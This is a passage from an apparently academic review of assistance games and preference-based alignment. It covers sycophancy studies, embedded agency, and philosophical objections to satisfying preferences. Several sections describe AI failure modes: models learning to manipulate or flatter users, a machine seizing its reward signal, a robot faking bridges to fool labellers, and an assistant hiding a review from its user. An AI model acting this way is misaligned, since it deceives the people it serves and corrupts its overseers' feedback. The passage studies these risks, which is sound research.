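No real people took part, so this is evidence about what such training rewards, not about how easily people change. The models also mostly learned to approve of what users already wanted. In one exception, users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking, and the model learned to push them towards it, but Williams and colleagues describe that setting as unrealistic.

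A milder version of this behaviour has reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's written goals for its models. The episode shows that a developer can release a system like this by accident, but not how much the users changed.

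### Sycophantic assistants and companions

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, were more likely to say they would use it again, and were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The last effect could come from a change of belief about who was in the right. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

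The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring a preference. Over three weeks, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations with an AI about personal problems or none. People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who talked to a sycophantic AI than among those who talked to a neutral one. The effect was small, appeared early, and lasted all three weeks. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt no less understood by them, and were no less humble about their opinions.

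An AI can change what people want even if it isn't set up to flatter them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and the share choosing an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal ones.

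This is a change in a stated preference, but it may come from a change of belief. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with an AI raised people's opinion of how supportive it could be. People may have been finding out what suited them all along, as in Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis, and that would be compatible with a fixed reward. The trial also relied on what people said they would choose and didn't track whom they turned to.

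A result in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is harder to explain as learning. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The conversations brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

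Over the month, people found conversations with the companion less engaging but became sorrier to stop. If their reward were fixed and they were only learning how enjoyable the companion was, they should have wanted it less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A defender of the standard assistance game could also treat attachment as part of the person's state, like hunger. The robot would then still need to know whether to satisfy the attachment or help the person out of it. It would infer that people came to value the companion more if it relied on how sorry they were to stop, but less if it relied on how engaging they found the conversations.

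## Arguments from agent foundations: person and machine in one world

A companion that changes how attached people are to it is hard to describe in an assistance game, because the formalism assumes the robot cannot change θ. Researchers in agent foundations, who study what it means to be an agent, object more generally that people and robots are physical systems in the same world, and that there is no natural boundary between the person who has the values and the surroundings the robot acts on.

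### The Cartesian boundary

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, so she can alter herself, and other things can alter her.

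Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one. The Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, is the assumption that an agent is like Alexei, who is separate from his environment and interacts with it only through defined observations and actions.

Both players in an assistance game are like Alexei, the agent in "Embedded Agency" who stands outside the world he acts on. The game keeps the human's reward parameters, θ, outside the world state, where no action by the assistant can alter them, and takes the human's policy as given. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a fixed rule turns the state and θ into probabilities for each human action. The assistant looks for its best response to that rule, and it can change the human's circumstances but not the rule itself.

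An earlier model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues, treats the human as part of the environment. In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately made the human an actor instead, and they describe this as crucial to modelling the human's reason to teach.

The robot's reason to defer also depends on the line. A robot gains nothing by waiting for something like lightning, and *The Off-Switch Game* points out that it also gains nothing by waiting for a human it treats as an ordinary part of the environment. In the first hotel example, if Alice still said yes 60% of the time but her answers were unrelated to the booking's value, asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 instead of 18, and the robot would book without asking.

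Putting Alice inside the world doesn't refute the theorem, because a physical Alice can still give answers that depend on what the booking is worth to her. But that dependence then comes from her brain and whatever carries her answers to the robot, and a capable robot might be able to change either.

### Improving the signal

The simplest version of this worry is wireheading, in which a machine that works for a reward signal takes control of the signal. If programmers reward the machine by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, a clever enough machine will try to seize the button.

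The machine loses this incentive if it evaluates each plan with its current utility function instead of predicting what the button will do. That function gives it no reason to seize the button. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski counts assistance games among such designs, since the robot aims for whatever is good according to θ and is only uncertain about θ. Demski calls the problem these designs avoid "the easy problem of wireheading."

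The hard problem is specifying what θ refers to. The robot's designers can't write down Alice's values, so they have to refer to them indirectly, for example as "whatever this person wants". Demski calls such a reference a stable pointer to value if it lets the machine pursue the values without giving it a reason to tamper with where they are stored.

Demski describes a robot that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can score well by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The designers can label such videos as failures, but they would have to foresee every trick.

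In a better design, the robot models the physical world and learns which physical situations people label as bridges. The video now fails for the right reason, which is that there is no bridge. But the labels fit two rules, "a bridge exists" and "people labelled this a bridge". The second rule always predicts the labels at least as well as the first, because it also predicts the labellers' mistakes. More examples can't rule it out, because that would take an example labelled both "bridge" and "not a bridge".

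Suppose the robot gives the rule about real bridges a probability of 99% and the rule about labels 1%. With the effort needed to build one bridge, it could trick people into labelling 1,000 fakes as bridges. A real bridge is worth 1 under both rules, because people would label it correctly. The fakes are worth nothing under the first rule and 1,000 under the second, or 10 on average, so the robot makes fakes. It would build the bridge if its score for labels could never reach 100, but to choose a safe limit, the designers would need to know roughly how much probability the robot gave the wrong rule.

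Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make the same point about rewards in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An agent that receives a large reward may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased us, and no observation can refute that. They are concerned about several remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning.

Inside the model, as a defender can point out, the robot gains nothing by faking a record of what Alice said, because θ is by definition what she wants. But whoever builds the robot has to connect θ to physical evidence, and that connection might be wrong in the way the bridge labels were. If the designers in effect define θ by Alice's answers, the robot has a reason to choose its questions strategically. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes agents that avoid a question, or word it to get the answer that suits their current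 values.

As a remedy, Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world with nobody to label it. This separates the two rules, but only if the robot can explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand. *The Pointers Problem* describes the wider trade-off. A machine can have the goal of cooperating with "human goals" while knowing very little about them, but this indirectness seems to bring back the problems of wireheading and manipulating people.

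Even with the boundary in place, a robot can have a reason to interfere with what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds such an incentive when the human is noisily rational. Suppose Alice is choosing between two hotels and knows which is better, but not whether the difference in value is 10 or 2, which are equally likely. A review would tell her. With a rationality parameter of β = 1, she almost never errs when she knows the difference is 10, but picks the worse hotel 12% of the time when she knows it is 2, so with the review she loses about 0.12 on average. Without the review, she expects a difference of 6, errs about 0.25% of the time and loses only 0.015 on average, so a robot that shares her payoff hides the review.

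### Which part of the world is Alice?

A robot that is supposed to serve a person must first identify that person. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system that learns what humans want could reliably identify "humans", and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. For example, a robot that counts anything its classifier labels as a contented person could score well by making dummies that look contented.

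Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, explains that game theory doesn't help here because its players are outside the game and their utility functions are given. Oesterheld replaces the game with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Nothing in the grid marks some cells as a player, so anyone who wants to satisfy preferences has to specify which patterns of cells have preferences and what those preferences are.

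Oesterheld's answer applies Bayes' rule to every pattern:

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern)

Here u is a possible utility function, and P(pattern | u) is the probability that someone trying to maximise u would have chosen that pattern. A pattern that serves u unusually well is probably "for" u. If many other patterns would serve u just as well, the evidence is weaker. This gives an answer for any object, but Oesterheld says the prior probabilities are ultimately subjective. So locating a person requires assumptions that can't come from observation, as does inferring the person's reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

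Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They consider four usual conditions for being an agent: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting one's behaviour to them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes beforehand. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has a goal if "keep the room at 20°" counts as one. For boundaries, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. The choice of boundary matters because it can change quantities such as the best policy. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

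The boundary between Alice and the rest of the world is sometimes unclear. Suppose she keeps her plans on her phone, and the robot deletes a reminder to go to the gym. If the phone is part of Alice, the robot has tampered with her. If not, it has only changed the state of the world, which the game allows. Similarly, if one assistant drafts her emails and another learns her preferences from them, the second has to determine which sentences count as her behaviour.

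Other fields don't offer a ready-made rule for identifying agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes the criteria for agency as unsettled across biology, cognitive science, AI and philosophy. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, notes that we can't always draw an agent's borders in advance and suggests finding them with integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness.

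Removing the reward parameter θ doesn't avoid the problem either. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains an assistant to maximise the influence of the human's actions on the future, but this still requires identifying which actions are the human's.

### Players smaller than their world

Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some of them out. Alexei can learn this way because his list includes the true world. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, since it would have to include a complete description of herself. The same is true of both players in a real assistance game.

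A Bayesian robot predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list, even if none is true. If it gave that hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000 at the start, its total log loss never exceeds the hypothesis's by more than log 1,000, or about 6.9. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without the truth on the list, the robot's beliefs can oscillate forever and its estimates of hidden quantities can be bad, and in an assistance game the hidden quantity is what the person wants.

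Suppose Alice picks cake over salad half the time, at random, but the robot considers only people who pick cake two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each cake doubles the odds that she is a cake lover, and each salad halves them. Once she has eaten ten more cakes than salads, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Her tally will eventually drift back, the robot will become just as sure that she prefers salad, and it will keep switching between the two conclusions however long it watches.

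A large gap in capability between the human and the machine causes further problems. Demski and Garrabrant imagine playing the game with a toddler, who may seem too confused to have any goal, or may seem to want almost anything, depending on how the adult sets up the questions. The toddler's goals may also concern things that don't exist. If a child wants Father Christmas to visit, no state in the robot's more accurate model satisfies the wish. An adult helped by a much more capable machine could be in a similar position.

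### Modelling someone who models you

In an assistance game, the robot's next belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the human action it observed, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a distinctive feature of these games. The human's best policy also depends on what the robot believes. If each tried to predict the other by simulating the other's reasoning, neither would ever finish.

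Game theory avoids this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of policies that are best responses to one another. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach gives the players knowledge of their world that real agents have to learn. A more general solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that predicts what any program will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use it need unlimited computing power.

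The common payoff makes this problem milder. In rock-paper-scissors, each player gains when the other predicts wrongly, whereas Alice and her robot both gain when they predict each other correctly. Designers can also end the regress by holding the human's policy fixed, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when they compute a best response. But the robot then cannot represent people who adapt to it, like the participants who answered fewer of a trained assistant's questions.

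### Every model has boundaries

An obvious reply is that all models simplify. Engineers build good thermostats without settling where the thermostat ends and its environment begins, and the Minecraft assistant acts only inside the game, where it can't reach the player's brain. For systems like these, the Cartesian boundary is accurate enough.

Demski and Garrabrant would accept much of this. They say they want to understand what agency is, not to link their puzzles directly to particular failures. Their practical concern is that dualism is an approximation that is especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter. This reply doesn't specify when that will happen, and a chatbot that talks to Alice every day already acts on her brain, which holds her preferences.

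Usefulness doesn't settle where to draw the line either. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. But even if an advertiser could best predict Alice's purchases by treating her and her phone as one system, that wouldn't show whose wishes the robot should serve.

### Diagrams that forbid a path

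A more precise reply uses causal diagrams. A designer draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, then looks for a path from the robot's decision to its score that runs through something the robot shouldn't influence, such as Alice's opinions. If there is no such path, the robot should have no incentive to influence that variable.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can mislead. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In their diagram, changes in the user's opinions don't affect the score, so the system seems to have no reason to cause them.

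But designers usually train such a model on past users. Suppose those users clicked more after angry posts had made them angrier. The model then predicts more clicks after angry posts, so the system shows angry posts. If people had reacted differently, the model and the recommendations would have been different too. Kenton and colleagues count this as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the diagram contains no forbidden path. They propose adding variables for how each part of the system works. They would trust the simpler diagram only if none of these variables depends on anything else, except those for how decisions are made.

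Designers can also adjust the reward so that an agent is indifferent to a chosen feature of its environment. According to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), this could still work on agents far more capable than their controllers. Designers can use both approaches to specify that Alice's opinions are off limits, but only after someone has made those opinions a variable that the system can measure.

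### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also propose a way to discover agents instead of assuming them. They define an agent as anything that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns to go left, its choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

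Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right diagram under certain assumptions, then apply it to an assistance game, which violates one of them. The method assigns all the decisions to a single agent, because it tells agents apart by their goals and the human and the robot have the same one. The common payoff, which is supposed to make the robot safe, therefore prevents the method from identifying the human as a separate agent. Kenton and colleagues think the underlying causal graph is still correct and that a later version of the method might separate the players by what each can remember. This seems plausible, since only the human sees θ.

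The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the real goal is missing, the method labels the causes of that goal as the goal. Suppose Alice wants quiet hotels because she sleeps better in them. An experimenter who leaves out sleep will conclude that she values quiet for its own sake, and a robot that relied on this conclusion might never offer her earplugs.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the method can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model but not in another drawing of essentially the same model. It instead proposes scoring a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we suppose that it pursues some goal. This score also depends on the variables. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment,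 which is easier in a simulation than in someone's life.

Goals that are easy to reach are hard to detect in this way. In a small grid world, an optimal policy's score for its true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the target grew from one square to two, because success became weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing that goal. When the program had to infer the goal, the score stayed above 30, since a policy that heads for the nearest target square looks as if it is aimed only at that square. By the same logic, a robot watching Alice would find plenty of evidence that she wants the hotel she searched for, but almost none that she wants air to breathe.

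## Philosophical arguments against satisfying preferences

Suppose a robot knows what Alice prefers, her preferences are stable, and nothing the robot does will distort them. In an assistance game, the robot then brings about whatever she prefers, because its payoff is her reward. The game therefore assumes preference satisfaction, the view that helping a person means bringing about what the person prefers. Philosophers and economists have raised objections to this view that apply even if the robot infers preferences perfectly.

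### Russell's case for preferences

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "preferences" to cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", not just a shopper's tastes. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he described a request for coffee as a small part of an overall preference structure. Alice wants coffee, but she doesn't want the robot to kill anyone or empty her bank account to get it. Her preferences also include any concern she has for her sister, or for strangers born a century from now.

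He also gives a moral reason for serving preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, so machines should pursue ours and respond to human values "whatever they are". One way to set out the argument is:

1. A powerful machine has to act on some objective.
2. People disagree about what makes a life good, and nobody has the authority to settle this for everyone else.
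3. A machine that acts on one theory of the good life imposes it on people who reject it.
4. A machine that acts on each person's own preferences doesn't do this.
5. So machines should act on people's preferences.

This argument doesn't require preferences to be wise. It only requires the alternatives to be worse.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices aren't a good enough target, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Misinformation is the easiest of these problems for Russell to handle. If Alice asks for the hotel by the station because she thinks it is quiet, but the robot knows it is above a nightclub, her broader preference for a good night's sleep gives the robot a reason to warn her.

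Adaptive preferences are harder. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made similar points about poverty and the position of women. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people from richer backgrounds. The argument is:

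1. People with few opportunities often learn to want less.
2. A robot that satisfies preferences gives people only what they want.
3. So it may do least for people who have had least.
4. A robot meant to benefit people shouldn't do that.

Suppose Alice grew up in a place where nobody expected women to study. She could train as an engineer, but all she wants is a cleaning job closer to home. The robot correctly infers her preferences and finds her the job, and she is pleased.

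But not all adaptation is bad. Someone who gives up on becoming a professional dancer at 50 and takes up gardening has adapted too, and few people would want a robot to keep serving the old ambition. Elster distinguished wants that shrink without our noticing from wants that we deliberately reshape. To apply a distinction like this to Alice, the robot needs some account of which opportunities a person ought to have. Nussbaum offers one, a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings. But such a list is a theory of the good life, which Russell hoped to avoid imposing. The imposition may be mild, since Gabriel reports that measures of this kind have won some agreement across cultures.

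### Acting from commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a neighbour's loneliness makes Alice unhappy and she visits to feel better, she acts from sympathy. Suppose instead that she has a concert ticket but has promised to visit the neighbour. She would enjoy the concert more, and guilt wouldn't spoil it, but she keeps her promise because she thinks she should. That is commitment. It leads to a dilemma about what "preference" means:

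1. People sometimes choose what they believe is worse for themselves.
2. If a preference is whatever guides someone's choices, satisfying it can leave them worse off.
3. If a preference is whatever is good for them, preferences don't explain all their choices.
4. So no single ranking can both explain what people do and measure how well their lives go.

An assistance game uses one reward for both purposes. It explains Alice's actions, and it scores the result.

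Russell defines preferences broadly, so they include Alice's concern for keeping her promises. The robot therefore drives her to her neighbour's house, which seems right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Russell's book as an example of work that aims at self-regarding preferences, but this seems inconsistent with his definition. The paper's mathematical objection is stronger, because a reward that depends only on the current state can't easily express the value of keeping a promise Alice made last week. The designer can add the promise to the state, as with hunger, although Carroll and colleagues accept that rewards may not be the best way to encode norms.

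However, the broad meaning weakens the link between preferences and benefit. If Alice devotes herself to a cause that will ruin her health, a robot that shares her payoff will help her pursue it. Russell could defend this as respect for her choice. A "beneficial" machine would then be one that serves her aims, whether or not they are good for her.

### Options that no single scale ranks

Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have supported similar claims with what is now called the small-improvement argument. The argument applies well to a choice described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose Alice has a job offer in the second country.

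1. After long thought, she doesn't prefer staying to emigrating, or emigrating to staying.
2. The employer adds £500 a year. She prefers the improved offer to the original one.
3. She still doesn't prefer the improved offer to staying.
4. If staying and the original offer were equally good in her eyes, the improved offer would beat staying.
5. So she doesn't rank either above the other, and she doesn't rank them as equal.

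No reward function can represent this. If staying is worth s and the original offer is worth m, Alice's lack of preference between them means that s = m. The improved offer is worth more than m, so it must also be worth more than s, and Alice should prefer it to staying, but she doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

Adding random error doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the raise is worth 1 and β = 2, so a noisily rational Alice picks the improved offer over the original 88% of the time. If she is evenly split between staying and the original offer, the model predicts that she will also pick the improved offer over staying 88% of the time. But someone with a preferential gap might remain evenly split. A robot using the model would treat £500 as a good enough reason for her to leave a democracy.

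A sceptic could say that Alice does have an exact ranking but can't detect it. She might notice a £500 difference between two salaries but miss it between two lives, because lives are harder to compare. This explains her behaviour and keeps the reward function, but it drops the assumption that she knows that function. Ordinary uncertainty about the two countries doesn't explain her behaviour, because if the options had the same expected value, an extra £500 would still decide her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

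*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that a machine has to act even when the options are incomparable. It can weigh the values against each other anyway, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which isn't feasible at scale. Asking is plainly right when Alice is deciding whether to emigrate, but it helps less in Spizzirri's example of a content moderation system, which has to trade free expression against safety in case after case.

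### Must a rational person rank everything?

Defenders of utility functions sometimes say that Alice would have to fill the gap in her preferences to be rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, completeness, requires a person to rank any two options or count them as equal.

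The usual argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose Alice holds the improved job offer. She doesn't prefer it to staying, so she might give it up and stay. She doesn't prefer staying to the original offer either, so she might then accept the original offer. She would then be £500 a year worse off than when she started.

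Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by Elliott Thornley and others to show that she can avoid this by following the rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can still give up the improved offer and stay, but she will then refuse the original offer. If incomplete preferences would be irrational only because they lead to losses like this, and the rule prevents those losses, then a rational person can have incomplete preferences and needn't maximise expected utility.

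A drawback of the rule is that it makes the right choice depend on the past. Two people who are both staying and both receive the original offer may have to treat it differently because one of them once held a better offer. Johan Gustafsson's defence of completeness assumes that only the choices still ahead should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the argument casts doubt on that assumption, which isn't obviously a requirement of rationality. So the case for completeness is weaker than many AI researchers suppose, though philosophers haven't settled the matter.

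Expected utility theory also provides no way to judge which preferences are worth having. It can describe someone who lives for their children and someone who lives for revenge equally well.

### From what people choose to what an AI ought to do

Hume's distinction between facts and values came up earlier as a limit on inferring preferences. It also applies when the preferences are known:

1. What people choose, and what they prefer, are facts about them.
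2. Facts alone never settle what anyone ought to do.
3. So learning people's preferences can't by itself settle what an AI ought to do.

Gabriel uses this argument against the hope that AI could become ethical just by learning from human choices, since people may choose wrongly. He applies it to methods such as inverse reinforcement learning. Designers still have to decide, for instance, whose behaviour the machine should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave terribly.

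The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest. The designer of an assistance game supplies the moral premise that the robot ought to do what the person prefers, and the robot uses data to learn what those preferences are. The game therefore doesn't derive what the robot ought to do from data alone. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, because assuming that human values take the form of a utility function is already a moral commitment, and one that Berlin's pluralism shows to be false. The first half of the reply is fair, so defenders need an argument like Russell's. The second half depends on Berlin being right, which the small-improvement argument supports but doesn't prove. Hume's point also applies to every rival target. For example, the case for an AI that follows norms people have agreed on needs the further premise that agreement makes norms binding.

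Spizzirri also raises an objection about values whose meaning changes as AI spreads. Suppose designers train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant then becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" now covers two different things, which the designers' definition doesn't separate. A robot in an assistance game could have the same problem, because it keeps learning about θ but only among the reward functions its designers allowed for. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for these problems undermine one another, but he doesn't claim to have proved that no remedy exists. He thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

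### What idealised preferences repair

The economist John Harsanyi gave a classic defence of preference satisfaction in a 1977 paper that Russell cites. Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person is that person's own preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He gave no weight to sadism, envy or malice.

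Idealising preferences in this way removes the problem of missing information almost by definition. It also helps with some adaptive preferences. If Alice rules out engineering because she believes women can't do it, the facts may change her mind. But more facts may not help if she already knows that women can do it and still feels that such work isn't for someone like her. In that case, it is unclear whether a "suitable state of mind" should exclude the effects of her upbringing.

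The other objections mostly survive:

- **Malice.** As Gabriel points out, Hume thought that full information and good reasoning about means were compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or others. Harsanyi's ban on malice works, but it is a moral rule placed on top of preferences. (Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending a life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals those are.)
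- **Commitment.** Better information doesn't make a costly promise good for Alice.
- **Incommensurability.** She could know everything about both countries and still prefer neither.
- **Facts and values.** What an ideal Alice would want is one more fact about her.

Idealisation also creates a difficulty for Russell's argument against imposing values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that every method of correcting preferences brings in standards from outside. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which choices to ignore because the person was addicted. The more a robot corrects Alice's actual preferences, the fewer of her errors it inherits, but the more it relies on its designers' idea of a clear-thinking person. How much it imposes on her is a matter of degree, since telling her about the nightclub imposes far less than choosing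 her career.

Edelman and colleagues prefer to state such standards openly. They propose "thick" models of value, which would separate values like love and responsibility from fads and addictions while leaving people to decide which values to hold. For example, an assistant asked about health might learn that the user means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a value, and Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far.

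Philosophers also defend satisfying preferences by appealing to autonomy. Even if a robot knew what was best for Alice, running her life against her wishes would wrong her. This is a strong reason to let her decide, but letting her decide isn't the same as satisfying her preferences. A robot that correctly predicted which career she would choose and signed her up for it without asking would give her what she wanted but take the decision away from her. Russell's broad definition of preferences covers this case if she also prefers to make her own decisions. It doesn't help if she is happy to hand them over, and Russell himself worries that people could grow feeble as machines take over running their civilisation.

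### Alternatives to preferences

Gabriel compares six things that an AI system could align with:

| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take my words too literally, as happened to King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | I may want things that harm me or others, or have learned to want too little |
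| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I could still want to harm myself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively good for me | Something can be in my interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Somebody has to choose the values |

Gabriel uses the 2016 assistance-game paper as an example of aligning AI with revealed preferences. That description fits the robot's evidence, which is the person's behaviour, better than its goal, which is what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward function could represent any of Gabriel's six targets for alignment, depending on how designers learn it. Most of the objections therefore apply to Russell's first principle, that machines should realise human preferences, rather than to the mathematics.

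Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, an AI could follow a user's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. Principles can also protect animals and future generations, whom users may not care about. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to build with. It suggests defining them as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else.

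### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target more completely than Gabriel does. They call the approach they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

1. Human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
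3. Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

An assistance game with one person relies on the first three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that preferences aren't basic. Knowing that Alice prefers one job to another doesn't tell us why. She may think that the job she prefers is honest work, or that it will give her time with her children. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Alice first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can in that situation, and then acts. The second stage produces her preferences, which are sometimes incomplete. They are good evidence of her values, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no reason to make satisfying them the goal.

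The critics accept reward functions for some narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against price, so one number can summarise what they want. A robot that only booked Alice's hotels could reasonably use a reward function. The critics object to using one for an assistant that helps with everything over many years.

For that, they propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as follows:

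- It doesn't presume to be certain about what the person wants, and it doesn't assume that a preference in one situation carries over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the person understand the options and stays neutral about which is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulation.
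- It respects other people too, and may refuse to help harm them.

If Alice asked for help with the job offer, such an assistant would lay out what each country offers and leave the decision to her. If she asked for help hurting a neighbour, it might refuse, whereas a robot in a two-player assistance game would have no reason to refuse unless hurting the neighbour conflicted with her other preferences.

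Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, though they call it something else. In RLHF, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it, so their ratings help a system learn a standard. Researchers seldom describe the work as teaching standards. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They drew the papers from those citing four influential works on training AI with human feedback, so the finding applies more to chatbots than to assistance games.

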